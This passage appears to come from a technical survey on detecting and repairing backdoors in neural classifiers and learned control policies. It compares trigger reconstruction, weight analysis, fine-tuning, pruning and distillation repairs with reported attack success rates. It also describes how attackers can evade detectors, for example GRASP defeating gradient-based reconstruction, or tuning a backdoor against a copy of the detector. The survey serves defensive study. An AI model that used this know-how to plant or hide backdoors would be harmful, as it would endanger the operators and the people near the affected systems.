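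All six backdoored models in the experiments had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts all had one below 2. The method was less reliable at identifying the label the attacker had chosen. Besides the right labels, it wrongly flagged 23 of the 1,283 labels in one face recogniser and one label in another. The paper describes these extra flags as useful warnings, because the labels are easier to attack, but someone using them to repair the first model would also try to remove 23 backdoors that nobody planted.

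The reconstructed trigger can also differ from the attacker's. When the attacker had poisoned the training data with a patch, the search found a similar patch in the same place. Two other face recognisers had triggers designed to excite particular neurons, and there the search found a pattern elsewhere in the image, between a sixth and an eleventh of the original's size. In one of them, the neurons most involved in the backdoor had an average activity of 2.1 on clean images, 8.1 with the reconstructed trigger and 17.1 with the original. The two triggers evidently activate some of the same neurons, but a repair based on the weaker, reconstructed trigger may leave the original partly working.

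### Triggers without a fixed pattern

A trigger can also be a slight warping of the whole image or a colour filter. Such a trigger changes nearly every pixel, so a search for a small patch will miss it. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) search the network's internal features instead. They noticed that when a trigger is present, a small group of neurons takes nearly the same values whatever else the image shows.

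The method splits the network into a first part that turns an image into features and a second part that turns features into a label. It then searches jointly for a mask that selects the trigger's neurons and a small image-editing network that acts as the trigger. Copying the edited images' average values at those neurons into the features of any clean image should produce the target label. The edited images must stay close to the originals, the selected neurons must vary little from one edited image to the next, and the mask must stay small. If the reconstructed trigger works more than 80% of the time, the method classifies the label as infected.

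The method classified 93% of models correctly, averaged over the paper's experiments on four image datasets. Against a warping trigger on traffic signs, it flagged 8 of 10 backdoored models and none of 10 clean ones. On handwritten digits, it flagged 9 of 10 backdoored models and 1 of 10 clean ones. Four older reconstruction methods classified between 50% and 75% of the same models correctly. The improvement looks real, but the error rates are uncertain. Zero false alarms on ten clean models is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true false-alarm rate of up to 26%.

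### What current detectors achieve

TrojAI, which started in 2020, is a much larger test. Its evaluators trained clean and backdoored models, kept some of them on a closed server, and let research teams submit detectors. The main score was the AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen backdoored model above a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

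Some teams reconstructed triggers. Others analysed only the weights, computing statistics such as extreme values, norms and singular values, then training an ordinary classifier on models already known to be clean or backdoored. Weight analysis is fast and needs no input data.

Two rounds used control policies trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. In LavaWorld, the agent must cross a grid to a goal square while avoiding lava. When the trigger rescales the numbers in the agent's observation, the backdoored agent walks into the lava. In the randomised version, the trigger is a cross of five lava squares, which can turn up naturally, so an attacker would not need to tamper with any sensor. The table compares these rounds with one on object detectors, which locate and name things in a picture.

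| Models | Weight statistics | Linear classifier on weights | Best reconstruction or sensitivity method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detectors | 0.75 | 0.51–0.56 | 0.93 |
| LavaWorld policies | 0.99 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Randomised LavaWorld policies | 0.95 | 0.81–0.89 | 1.00 |

SRI International, a research institute, achieved the perfect scores on the lava policies. Its detector uses ordinary states to compute how strongly the agent's outputs respond to small changes in each part of the observation, without reconstructing a trigger. In an example from Reese and colleagues, a clean agent's response to the lava steers it away, but the backdoored agent has no such response even when the trigger is absent. A version carried over from the first lava world to the second without tuning scored 0.98. This is the best evidence so far that someone can detect a backdoor in a control policy without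 knowing the trigger.

An operator should expect worse results, mainly because these detectors were trained on labelled examples. The linear classifier's datasets held 238 policies for the first lava round and 222 for the second. A warehouse operator has one controller, and would have to train a couple of hundred clean and backdoored ones for comparison, guessing at the kind of trigger. That seems feasible for a network with 100,000 parameters, but for a vehicle that steers by camera it could cost more than replacing the controller.

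The performance of backdoor detectors also varies widely between kinds of model. The linear classifier was nearly perfect on LavaWorld and close to guessing on object-detection models. The evaluators ran each backdoor detector from three image-classification rounds on the other two rounds' models. Several that did well on their own round did poorly on the others, although one team's detectors generalised better with each round. A large network can spread a backdoor over many tiny weight changes, so weight analysis is easier on small controllers.

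Better statistics will not remove every false alarm, because networks pick up shortcuts from their training data without any attacker, such as treating grass as evidence of a cow. Reese and colleagues found that people can exploit these "natural trojans" much like planted ones. A detector that flags one has found a real weakness but not an attack, which matters to an operator considering suing the supplier.

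### Why controllers are harder to scan

Neural Cleanse needs a list of labels to try, but the warehouse robot outputs two continuous wheel speeds. Younesi and colleagues say the method suits such controllers poorly for this reason and because it assumes that triggers are made of pixels. A tester could divide each wheel's speed range into 20 bands and try all 400 combinations. But the trigger sizes would then mean less, since a small change in the goal's position should change the wheel speeds slightly.

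With some adaptation, Neural Cleanse's search for shortcuts can still work for the stopping attack. A clean controller stops the robot only when it has reached its goal. To force a stop regardless of the other inputs, a tester would have to overwrite four of the five input numbers, setting the robot's position and the goal to the same point. In the backdoored controller, the tester needs to overwrite only two, because setting the position to (350, 350) stops the wheels for any heading and any goal.

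The speed-up attack gives a search no single output to look for, because the boosted wheel speeds differ from state to state. The tester needs a reference for comparison, and here could use the geometric controller that the network learned to copy. Running both on the same inputs and listing the states where they disagree would expose either attack, provided the inputs include the trigger. Most camera-driven controllers have no reference controller like this.

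Reaching the trigger is a separate difficulty, because the trigger is a place and the tester can't add it to any input like a patch. Younesi and colleagues do not give the floor's size, so assume again that it is 4 by 4 metres. The 20 by 20 cm trigger square then covers 0.04 / 16 = 0.25% of positions. If the backdoor also required a heading within a particular 10-degree range, the share would fall to 0.0025 × 10/360, or about 7 × 10⁻⁵. The attack in the paper had no heading condition, but Younesi and colleagues suggest adding one to make triggers more specific. A condition on the goal would reduce the share further.

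| Trigger condition | Share of states | Random states needed for a 95% chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the square | 2.5 × 10⁻³ | 1,200 |
| And heading within 10 degrees | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 43,000 |
| And goal within one 20 cm square | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 17 million |

If the 100,000 time steps logged to train the clean controller had covered the floor evenly, about 250 would have fallen in the square, and only about seven of those would also have had the right heading. Abnormal behavior in seven steps would barely change the average tracking error. These figures are for states picked at random, which would be a poor way to test this controller because a single docking run takes the robot straight to the trigger. Testers should concentrate on the states the robot visits most and on those where a failure would do the most harm. However, an attacker can work out which states those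 are and choose a trigger outside them.

Some triggers need more than a single state. The TrojAI evaluators built a maze in which a policy with memory sees a pattern of wall colours and takes the wrong turn later, when the colours are out of view. They also built a simulated wheeled robot with continuous actions. When other moving objects flank or follow the robot, it drives at an obstacle. TrojAI's result tables for weight analysis and trigger reconstruction include neither environment, so it is unclear how well its detectors would work on a controller like the warehouse robot's.

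A single odd action is also weak evidence in a closed loop. The clean warehouse network does not copy its teacher exactly, and a brief jump in wheel speed may be an ordinary error that the next step corrects. It makes more sense to judge whole drives by how they end. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) and *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) do this for policies that face an opponent, where the trigger is a series of moves by that opponent. In *Plan2Cleanse*, the tester controls the opponent and scores each step as

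r⁻ = −R(s, a, a′)

where R is the agent's normal reward in state s, a is the agent's action and a′ is the opponent's. The search looks for the sequence of opponent moves with the highest total score, which is the sequence that hurts the agent most, and it tries to use as few simulated runs as possible. It can start again from any intermediate state, because what happens next depends only on the current state and the moves still to come.

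This approach needs no guess about what a trigger looks like, and someone could apply it to a car by letting the search control the surrounding traffic. But a good opponent also beats a clean agent, and a reckless enough driver can cause a crash with any car. As with any count of triggered failures, the result means little until the tester has run the same sequence against a clean policy. *PolicyCleanse* concedes that an attacker who knows the method can design around it, but argues that this would make the backdoor weaker and more conspicuous. A search can also miss what it is looking for, as one automated search for unsafe behaviour in a backdoored cruise controller did (see the section on proving bounds). *BehaviorGuard* (2026) and *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) describe methods that watch for triggers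 while the policy is running, which belong with the repair of control policies.

### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose 1% of the controllers from a certain source have a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones. These are assumed rates, but not pessimistic ones given the results above. Out of 10,000 controllers:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with a backdoor | 90 | 10 |
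| 9,900 clean | 495 | 9,405 |

Of the 9,415 controllers that pass the scan, 10 have a backdoor, or about 0.1%. Of the 585 that are flagged, 90 have one, or about 15%, so more than five in six flags are false alarms. Passing the scan lowers the probability of a backdoor roughly tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%.

Whether a 0.1% chance of a backdoor is low enough depends on the limit set beforehand. The last section's example allowed a residual failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for a trigger that turns up by accident once in 10,000 hours. A backdoor that nobody has found or repaired works nearly every time, so a 0.1% chance of one means about one failure per 1,000 encounters with the trigger, averaged over all the controllers that passed. This is five times the limit, and the gap is far wider for deliberate triggers.

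The result is sensitive to the detection rate and the prior, the two numbers an operator knows least about. If the detector catches only half of the backdoors, because the trigger is of a kind it was not trained on, the risk after a clean scan is about 0.5%, hardly better than with no scan. If the operator has just found a backdoor in another model from the same supplier and sets the prior at 50%, the risk after a clean scan is still 9.5%.

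A second scan helps only to the extent that it catches backdoors the first one missed. If the two scans' errors were independent, another pass at the same rates would reduce the 0.1% to about 0.01%. But most trigger-reconstruction methods follow gradients towards a small, consistent trigger, so they will tend to miss the same backdoors. Reese and colleagues describe a technique attackers can use to exploit this, called GRASP, which alters how the model's output varies around the trigger. It defeated gradient-based reconstruction without weakening the attack. An attacker with a copy of the detector can also keep adjusting a backdoor until it passes, and then the 90% detection rate no longer applies.

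An operator also should not treat a detector's output as the probability of a backdoor. TrojAI initially scored detectors on their stated probabilities, but found these poorly calibrated even when the verdicts were right. It switched to AUC, which only measures how well a detector ranks backdoored models above clean ones. Someone still has to choose a threshold and measure how many false alarms it produces on clean controllers of the same type.

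### What a repair needs from detection

Some repairs require only that the detector flag the controller. These include fine-tuning on clean data and distillation, in which a new network learns from the old one's outputs. An operator could even skip scanning and apply them to every controller. But every repaired network has to be tested again, and in the example above about 85% of the flagged controllers would be repaired and retested unnecessarily.

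Other repairs need the trigger, and the most direct one trains the controller to act correctly while the trigger is present. In Min and colleagues' retraining tests, the backdoor did not return in image classifiers repaired this way, which justifies using a lot of computing time to reconstruct the trigger accurately. The two face recognisers with the misplaced triggers illustrate the risk that a repair may work against the reconstructed trigger but only partly against the real one. If an incident has already revealed the real trigger, the repairer should use it and reserve the search for triggers that are still unknown.

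Knowing only the target action is less useful but still helps. If the target action is a surge in wheel speed, the repairer can search for input changes that push the controller towards a surge and train against them, without knowing which one the attacker chose.

Weight analysis gives only a score, without identifying a trigger or an action. Reese and colleagues suggest using it as a quick screen, then trying to reconstruct a trigger for the models it flags. If an operator has only one controller and already doubts its origin, the screen saves little work, and the operator may as well start with the reconstruction.

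## Removing the backdoor by fine-tuning, pruning and distillation

Someone repairing a backdoored network can train it further on clean data, train it to ignore a reconstructed trigger, remove the neurons that carry the backdoor, or transfer its good behaviour to another network. Researchers developed nearly all of these methods on image classifiers, so clean performance below means accuracy on ordinary images. The residual is the ASR of the original trigger after the repair. Almost any of the methods brings the ASR of an easy backdoor from about 100% to below 10%, but the same method may leave the ASR of a hard one above 50%, and the repairer usually can't tell in advance which kind the network has.

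### Fine-tuning on clean data

The simplest repair is to continue the original training on a small set of clean examples, usually 0.1% to 10% of the size of the original training set. The repairer doesn't need to know the trigger or which neurons it uses, and assumes only that the examples are clean and resemble the inputs the network will receive in deployment.

The weakness of this repair is that training changes a network mainly where it makes mistakes. A classifier puts out a probability p for each label. With the usual loss function, cross-entropy, the error signal at the output for each label is

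error signal = p − y

where y is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. Every weight update is built from these signals. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 99%, the signal for that label is −0.01. At a probability of 10% it would be −0.9, ninety times as large. A well-trained backdoored network is nearly always right on clean examples, so fine-tuning barely moves its weights, including those that carry the backdoor.

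Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found some evidence for this explanation in *BackdoorBench*, a large benchmark of attacks and repairs. As they increased the poisoned share of the training data, the ASR after fine-tuning rose at first, then fell sharply. For one attack, they compared networks trained with 5% and 10% poisoning. Before the repair, the network with 5% poisoning classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly, compared with 92% for the network with 10%. Fine-tuning then changed the neurons' response to triggered images much more in the network with 10% poisoning. Wu and colleagues suggest the difference in fit as a possible reason. If they are right, a backdoor made with less poisoned data can be harder to remove by fine-tuning, as well as harder to notice.

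The problem is worse for a neuron that responds only to the trigger. Suppose the neuron outputs a = max(0, w·x + b) and passes the result on with weight v. The gradient update to v is proportional to a, and the update to w is zero whenever the neuron is off. On clean examples a = 0, so both updates are zero. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, still applies, but with a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay of 0.0005, 1,000 steps shrink such a weight by only about 0.5%. Most real backdoors spread over many neurons, some of which also respond a little to clean images, and this is probably why fine-tuning works at all.

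For a controller, the choice of clean data may matter more than the amount. In the stopping attack on the warehouse robot, the second network already outputs m = 1 everywhere outside the square around the charger, so recordings of drives through the aisles produce no error in it and leave it unchanged. Recordings of correct docking do produce an error, because the network outputs 0 inside the square, where m should be 1. When the trigger is a place or situation that occurs in normal work, clean examples from there contain both the trigger and the correct output. A repairer who doesn't know the trigger can still collect such examples by recording every place and manoeuvre the robot is meant to handle.

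In *MEDIC*, Xu, Tao and colleagues ran plain fine-tuning five times against each of nine attacks. Most of their tests used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and gave the repairer 5% of the training data. Fine-tuning cut the ASR of a simple patch from 100% to 3%. Against a clean-label attack, in which the attacker leaves the training labels correct, the ASR was still 89% on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points between runs. The network lost three to six points of accuracy in these two cases.

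### Making fine-tuning move the weights further

Later methods also use clean data, but change the training so that the weights move even when the network makes few mistakes. FT-SAM does this with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that still perform well after a small disturbance:

minimise over θ: the maximum of L(θ + ε) over all ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the error on clean data and ε for a change to the weights of size at most ρ. At each step, the optimiser moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the error fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. The displaced network makes larger errors, so the optimiser has something to correct even if the original network classifies every example correctly. The extra gradient roughly doubles the computation per step.

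FST, short for feature-shift tuning, concentrates on the final layer, which turns the network's internal features into a decision. It restarts that layer from random weights and adds a penalty for resembling the old ones:

loss = L + α · ⟨W, W₀⟩

W₀ holds the old final-layer weights, W the new ones, and ⟨W, W₀⟩ is the sum of the products of their matching entries. FST keeps the overall size of W fixed, so the optimiser can't reduce the penalty just by shrinking or enlarging the weights. The penalty breaks the old link between the trigger's features and the attacker's label, and fine-tuning then shifts the features as well. However, the shift can be too small. Min and colleagues undid FST, among other repairs, with brief retraining.

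Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, start from the observation that backdoored networks settle in sharper minima than clean ones. A minimum is sharp if a small change to the weights raises the error steeply. They measure sharpness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the error's second derivatives. In a network with a patch backdoor, this eigenvalue fell from 574 to 2.8 after their repair.

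Computing the Hessian at every training step would take too long, so their method, FIP, penalises a cheaper quantity. This is the trace of the Fisher information matrix F, which is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the correct label, added up over all the weights. The full objective is

L(θ) + η_F · Tr(F) + (η_r / 2) · Σᵢ F̄ᵢ · (θᵢ − θ̄ᵢ)²

where θ̄ᵢ is the value of weight i before the repair, F̄ᵢ measures how much that weight mattered for clean examples, and the two η are settings. The term with Tr(F) flattens the minimum. The sum holds the weights that matter most for clean performance close to their old values and lets the others move. A fast version changes only the singular values of each weight matrix. In one layer that the paper gives as an example, this means adjusting 256 numbers instead of 819,200. On average the fast version repaired a CIFAR-10 network in 21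 seconds, against 92 for the full one.

Over 14 attacks on CIFAR-10, FIP left an average ASR of 3.5%, with individual attacks between 0.4% and 14.6%, and reduced accuracy by 2.3 points. FT-SAM left an average of 5.0%, with a range of 0.7% to 18.8%, and reduced accuracy by 4.5 points. FIP's flattening term contributed less than the theory might suggest. When Karim and colleagues removed it, the average ASR over eight attacks rose from 1.5% to 4.6%. The rest of the method therefore removed most of the backdoor, and sharpness may be more a symptom of a backdoor than its cause. An attacker who knows about FIP can also train a flatter backdoor. In the strongest version tested, this lowered the ASR before repair from 100% to 76%, but raised the ASR after repair from 1.9% to 7.0%.

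A repaired network can also have a low ASR and still misclassify many triggered images. One of the 14 attacks, SIG, uses a faint wave pattern over the whole image as its trigger. After FIP, the network gave the attacker's label to only 0.9% of triggered images, but it gave the correct label to just 55%. The remaining 44% received wrong labels that the attacker had not chosen. Ordinary mistakes explain perhaps 13 of those 44 points, judging by the accuracy on clean images. Similarly, if a car no longer accelerated when the trigger appeared but braked at random instead, its ASR would be close to zero.

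Karim and colleagues acknowledge that FIP is not guaranteed to remove a backdoor, and write that safety-critical applications need a provable defence. Most learned controllers for vehicles and plants are safety-critical. None of the other methods here has such a guarantee for real attacks either. The section on proving bounds covers what can be proved.

### Training against a reconstructed trigger

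Someone repairing a network can reconstruct the trigger, for instance with Neural Cleanse, add it to clean images, and train the network on these images with their correct labels. The network now makes large errors on the training examples, so the weight updates are large. But if the reconstruction is inaccurate, part of the real backdoor may still work.

I-BAU searches for the trigger and trains against it in alternation. It solves a two-level problem:

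minimise over θ: the maximum, over all ‖δ‖ ≤ c, of the average of L(f(x + δ), y)

The inner level of Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning (I-BAU) searches for a single pattern δ, no larger than c, that causes the most errors when added to every clean image x. The outer level changes the weights θ of the network f so that it gives the correct labels y despite the pattern. Because the worst pattern depends on the current weights, I-BAU's gradient includes how the pattern would shift as the weights change, rather than treating it as fixed. This is the "implicit" part of the name. The method needs only clean examples, without a guess at the attacker's label.

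The search can fail in two ways. The real trigger may warp the image or consist of ordinary objects, rather than being a small pattern added to the image. The worst pattern may also exploit a weakness unrelated to the attacker, in which case training removes that weakness and leaves the backdoor. In tests by Karim and colleagues, I-BAU left an average ASR of 9.0% over the 14 attacks and lowered accuracy by about five points. Its worst result, 24%, was on a composite attack, where the trigger is a combination of features that also occur separately in clean images. On video clips of human actions, I-BAU cut the ASR from 81% to 20%, while FIP cut it to 12%. Karim and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of approximating a trigger across many frames, which suggests that I-BAU may also do poorly on controllers that steer by camera.

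BTI-DBF, another trigger-based repair, first learns which internal features the network needs to classify clean images. It then trains an image-editing network to alter images so that those features stay the same while all the others change as much as possible. The altered images serve as triggered examples, and the repairer fine-tunes the original network on them, with correct labels, together with clean data. This approach can find triggers that don't have a fixed shape or position, but it must separate the backdoor's features from the useful ones, which is easier for a strange patch than for a trigger made of ordinary things.

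The retraining by Min and colleagues also undid BTI-DBF, which repairs the network using a recovered trigger, but it did not undo a repair that used the attacker's exact trigger. The recovered trigger was evidently good enough to stop the attack in ordinary tests, but not to erase what the network had learned.

### Pruning

Fine-Pruning, from 2018, targets the neurons that plain fine-tuning can't change. The repairer runs clean examples through the network, records how active each neuron is, and removes the least active ones step by step. Fine-tuning then restores some of the lost accuracy. The method assumes that the backdoor's neurons are dormant on clean data. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Fine-Pruning cut the ASR of a simple patch attack from 100% to 5% but left that of the clean-label attack at 99.6%, so the clean-label backdoor evidently did not depend on dormant neurons. On photographs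 containing several kinds of object, Karim and colleagues found that Fine-Pruning left an ASR of 62–70%, while fine-tuning without pruning left 17–19%.

Adversarial neuron pruning, or ANP, removes sensitive neurons instead of idle ones. It relies on the observation that small changes to a backdoored network's weights can make it give the attacker's label even to clean images. The method searches for the changes to each neuron's weights that cause the most errors on clean data, while learning a mask between 0 and 1 for each neuron that balances accuracy with unchanged weights against accuracy under those changes. The repairer then removes every neuron whose mask value is below a threshold. Karim and colleagues point out that the best threshold can vary with the dataset and the attack, and a repairer who doesn't know the trigger has no direct way to find that threshold.

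Channel Lipschitz pruning, or CLP, doesn't need any data. A channel is a filter in an image network, and its Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. CLP calculates an upper bound on this constant from the weights alone, and removes a channel if

bound > mean + u · standard deviation

with the mean and standard deviation taken over all channels in the same layer. If they were 2.0 and 0.5 and u were 3, CLP would remove the channels with a bound above 3.5. The reasoning is that a small trigger can override everything else in an image only if some channels amplify it strongly. Wu and colleagues found that the ASR after CLP mostly rises with the share of poisoned training data. They suggest that heavier poisoning spreads the backdoor over more neurons, which makes it harder to remove them all and keep the accuracy. A widespread backdoor could also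 raise the layer's mean and standard deviation, so that its channels no longer look unusual.

All three methods are less effective when the same neuron serves both clean images and the backdoor, because removing it lowers accuracy and keeping it preserves part of the attack. Across the nine attacks Xu and colleagues tested, ANP lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, about twice as much as most other repairs, and still left an average ASR of 31%. In the comparison by Karim and colleagues, ANP did worst on the composite attack, with an ASR of 26%.

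Shared neurons are probably common in controllers. For example, the trigger for the backdoored car in the first section is a combination of speeds and distance, and the car needs the neurons that register that combination to follow any car safely. A backdoor triggered by a coloured patch in the corner of a camera image is more like the attacks that pruning handles well.

### Distillation

In neural attention distillation, or NAD, the repairer first fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored network on clean data. This copy becomes the teacher, and the original backdoored network becomes the student. The student then trains on clean images with an extra penalty for attending to different parts of the image than the teacher does. For a given layer, the attention map is

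A = Σ |F_c|²

where F_c is the output of channel c at each position in the image. The training minimises

L + β · Σ ‖ A_student / ‖A_student‖ − A_teacher / ‖A_teacher‖ ‖

with the sum taken over several layers. Attention maps combine all the channels, so the comparison gives the student an error signal in places where its answers are already correct.

The teacher comes from plain fine-tuning and may still carry the backdoor, and Xu and colleagues note that NAD's success depends on how well that fine-tuning worked. Against the clean-label attack, fine-tuning alone left an ASR of 89% and NAD left 96%, a difference within the variation between runs. On a traffic-sign backdoor triggered by a polygon, NAD left an ASR of 19%, compared with 60% for fine-tuning, but it lowered accuracy by four points, while fine-tuning lowered it by less than one. On Karim and colleagues' photographs with several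 kinds of object, NAD left an ASR of 19–27%, slightly worse than fine-tuning alone.

MEDIC, the method introduced by Xu and colleagues, copies the backdoored network into a new one with the same structure and fresh weights. Because the structures match, each neuron in the new network has a counterpart in the old one, and the training can make their outputs agree. If every neuron had to agree, the copy would tend to end up with the old weights and therefore the old backdoor. MEDIC avoids this by weighting each neuron by its importance for the particular image:

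clone loss = average over x of Σᵢ wᵢ(x) · ((f*ᵢ(x) − fᶜᵢ(x)) / σᵢ)²

Here f*ᵢ is the output of neuron i in the old network, fᶜᵢ is its output in the copy, and σᵢ is the neuron's usual variation. The importance is

wᵢ(x) = √(activation score × impact score)

The activation score is high if the neuron responds unusually to this image, and the impact score is high if changing the neuron's output would strongly affect the classification. The new network copies a neuron's behaviour only if both scores are high. It also learns the correct labels in the usual way.

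If a neuron serves both clean images and the backdoor, the copy learns only how it responds to clean images, whereas pruning can't separate the two roles. Without importance weighting, the copy's average ASR was 36%, so a teacher can pass on a backdoor even when the student is trained only on clean examples. With the weighting, average ASR was 8.5%, accuracy fell by about two points, and a repair usually took 15 minutes. Against two attacks designed to defeat MEDIC, the ASRs were 7% and 4%. Its worst ASRs were 17% and 18%, and plain fine-tuning did just as well on the simplest patch.

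### How the repairs compare

The average over attacks leaves out most of what someone removing a backdoor needs to know, so this table uses Xu and colleagues' results for all nine attacks, each averaged over five runs.

| Repair | Average ASR | Lowest and highest ASR | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 34–100% | – |
| Fine-tuning | 48% | 3–95% | 2.2 |
| Fine-Pruning | 42% | 5–100% | 2.1 |
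| ANP | 31% | 2–74% | 4.3 |
| NAD | 37% | 3–96% | 2.5 |
| MEDIC | 8% | 2–18% | 2.1 |

Every method in the table nearly eliminates at least one backdoor, but all the older methods leave at least one other backdoor mostly working. Any method in the table could have looked successful in a paper that tested only the simple patch.

The older methods did much worse in these tests than in other papers. ANP left the clean-label attack at 70% here and at 6% in Karim and colleagues' tests, although both teams used CIFAR-10. One likely reason is data augmentation, randomly altering the training images so that a network learns to cope with variation. Xu and colleagues used augmentation throughout, and found that a backdoor planted with it was much harder to remove. The two teams also used different networks, so augmentation may not explain the whole gap. An operator can't look up the residual for a given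 attack and repair, because it also depends on how the attacker trained the network.

Both teams also tested their own method against its competitors, and each team's own had the lowest average on CIFAR-10. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, had no method of their own to promote. They ran more than 3,000 experiments with existing defences, including NAD and I-BAU, at their default settings, covering five attacks, four network designs and three datasets. The next table gives their results on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, averaged over attacks and network designs. It includes BadExpert, a defence that left the attacks largely intact, as a rough guide to the ASR without repair.

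| Poisoned share of training data | NAD: ASR | NAD: accuracy | I-BAU: ASR | I-BAU: accuracy | BadExpert: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 68% | 0.6% | 40% | 0.7% |
| 0.5% | 32% | 65% | 25% | 39% | 67% |
| 1% | 33% | 65% | 25% | 40% | 74% |
| 5% | 21% | 62% | 26% | 39% | 88% |
| 20% | 25% | 62% | 26% | 38% | 99% |

Neither repair got the average ASR below 20% at any level of poisoning. I-BAU's ASR looks slightly better at the lower levels, but its networks misclassified about three clean images in five. The top row shows that repairing without scanning first can damage an unpoisoned network, which had 40% accuracy after I-BAU and 68% after NAD. The 0.6% ASR in that row is a floor, since ordinary mistakes produce that rate even without a backdoor.

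Results again varied widely across attacks. On CIFAR-100, NAD cut the success rate of simple local triggers to 1% or less and kept accuracy at 60–70%. Narcissus, a clean-label attack whose trigger resembles the target class, survived most repairs. Methods that did suppress it mostly destroyed the network's accuracy as well. Narcissus appears to be missing from the two bottom rows, because poisoning an entire class of CIFAR-100 reaches only 1% of the data. NAD's improvement from 33% to 21% may therefore come from leaving out the hardest attack.

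Abad and colleagues found that both NAD and I-BAU ruined the network on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million full-sized photographs, and that I-BAU left it with almost no accuracy. Yet Karim and colleagues report that I-BAU lowered accuracy on ImageNet by only six points and left an average ASR of 7%. The most plausible explanation is tuning, because Abad and colleagues deliberately kept the default settings, and concede that this probably understates what several methods can do. Their figures are closer to what someone would get by running the downloaded code unchanged. An expert with time and a known trigger to test against might get results closer to those of Karim and colleagues.

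The result of a repair also depends on chance. The 2025 benchmark includes an experiment repeated ten times for each defence, with a simple patch and 0.5% poisoning. Accuracy was stable for most methods, but the ASR fluctuated strongly for more than half. A repairer who runs a method once may get an unusually good or bad network, and should repeat the repair before deciding that the method works.

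Even the lowest of these residuals are far above the limits set earlier. FIP's lowest ASR in its main comparison was 0.24%, for a patch on traffic signs, which is twelve times the 0.02% limit for the rare accidental trigger.

### Choosing a repair

An operator who can train a new controller from trustworthy sources should usually do that instead of repairing the old one. For the warehouse robot, the geometric controller can produce another 100,000 clean time steps in simulation, and the robot's network is small enough to train with little compute. The new network can't inherit a backdoor from the old weights because it doesn't use them, but the training code and the simulator must also be clean. Training from scratch may be impractical for a large camera-driven controller whose training data came from thousands of hours of driving.

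If the operator has the training data but suspects that some of it is poisoned, they can try to filter the data and retrain. Metasift, which selects data before training, was the only defence in the 2025 benchmark that worked on ImageNet-1K, where it brought the ASR close to zero with an accuracy of 66–80%. But on CIFAR-100 it left an accuracy of 9–13%, so relying on it without checking the resulting network would be risky.

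A repairer who knows the exact trigger should train the network on examples that pair the trigger with the correct actions, using varied angles, distances and lighting. Otherwise the network may learn to ignore only the version in the training set. This training does not address any other triggers, so it makes sense to follow it with a repair that uses only clean data. The second repair matters more if the repairer has only a reconstruction of the trigger.

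Without the trigger, the choice of method depends mostly on how much clean data there is. With a few thousand examples, MEDIC has the best record on stubborn backdoors, although the evidence comes from its own developers. With a few dozen, FIP looks better. Given 50 images, it cut the ASR of a simple patch attack on CIFAR-10 to 5.9% and kept 87% accuracy, down from 93%. FT-SAM left an ASR of 8.5% and kept 84% accuracy. With ten images, one per class, FIP still reached an ASR of 7.4% with 84% accuracy, while ANP left 65% with 56% accuracy. The ANP figures may be unreliable, because the paper's ANP results for 500 images are identical to those it gives elsewhere for I-BAU, which suggests a mix-up in the table. These tests used the easiest kind of attack, so harder backdoors would probably need more data. CLP is an option when there is no clean data, but then the operator can't measure how much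 clean performance is lost.

Backdoors are harder to remove at larger scale. Karim and colleagues found that ANP and I-BAU became less effective on ImageNet, and suggest that vulnerable neurons are harder to identify in a large network. Tuning only the singular values keeps the computation manageable, and FIP worked about as well on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10.

The repair's settings, such as the pruning threshold or the strength of a penalty, also matter more for large networks. A stronger setting usually lowers both the ASR and accuracy, but a repairer who doesn't know the trigger can measure only accuracy. They will be tempted to choose the gentlest setting, which is the most likely to leave the backdoor working. To avoid this, they can plant their own backdoor in a copy of the controller, using a trigger of the kind they suspect, and choose the settings that remove it. Planting several kinds,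 including a clean-label backdoor trained with augmentation, would guard against tuning the repair to an easy case.

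## Repairing control policies

The repairs in the last section restore a classifier's correct labels, but a control policy usually has no list of correct actions to restore. A policy trained by reinforcement learning receives a reward at every step, and people judge it by its return, the total reward over a run (an episode). Later rewards usually count for slightly less:

return = r₀ + γ · r₁ + γ² · r₂ + …

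Here rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number just below 1. By this measure, a repair works if the return with the trigger present recovers to its normal level. But an average return, like the warehouse robot's averaged interference score, can hide rare failures.

The trigger is often harder to reproduce as well. If it is a series of moves by an opponent or a particular traffic situation, the repairer has to control the opponent or the traffic to produce it.

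The clean data also depend on the policy, because in a closed loop its actions determine what it measures next. Recordings made before a repair may therefore leave out states that the repaired policy visits. A repair can also change the exposure rate. If the repaired warehouse robot drove less efficiently, it would need to charge more often and would therefore enter the square around the charger more often.

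### Filtering the observations

In *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Bharti and colleagues clean the policy's observations without changing its weights. Their method, subspace sanitisation, relies on observations in normal operation varying much more in some directions than in others.

Suppose a robot reports the speeds of its two wheels and mostly drives straight. The two readings rise and fall together, so if clean readings are plotted against each other, the points lie close to a diagonal line. The method moves every new measurement to the nearest point on that line. If a trigger raises the left reading by 2 and lowers the right one by 2, the point moves perpendicular to the line, and the method removes the whole change. If a trigger raises both readings by 2, the point moves along the line, and the method removes none of the change. If a trigger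 raises only the left reading by 2, the method turns that change into a rise of 1 in both readings.

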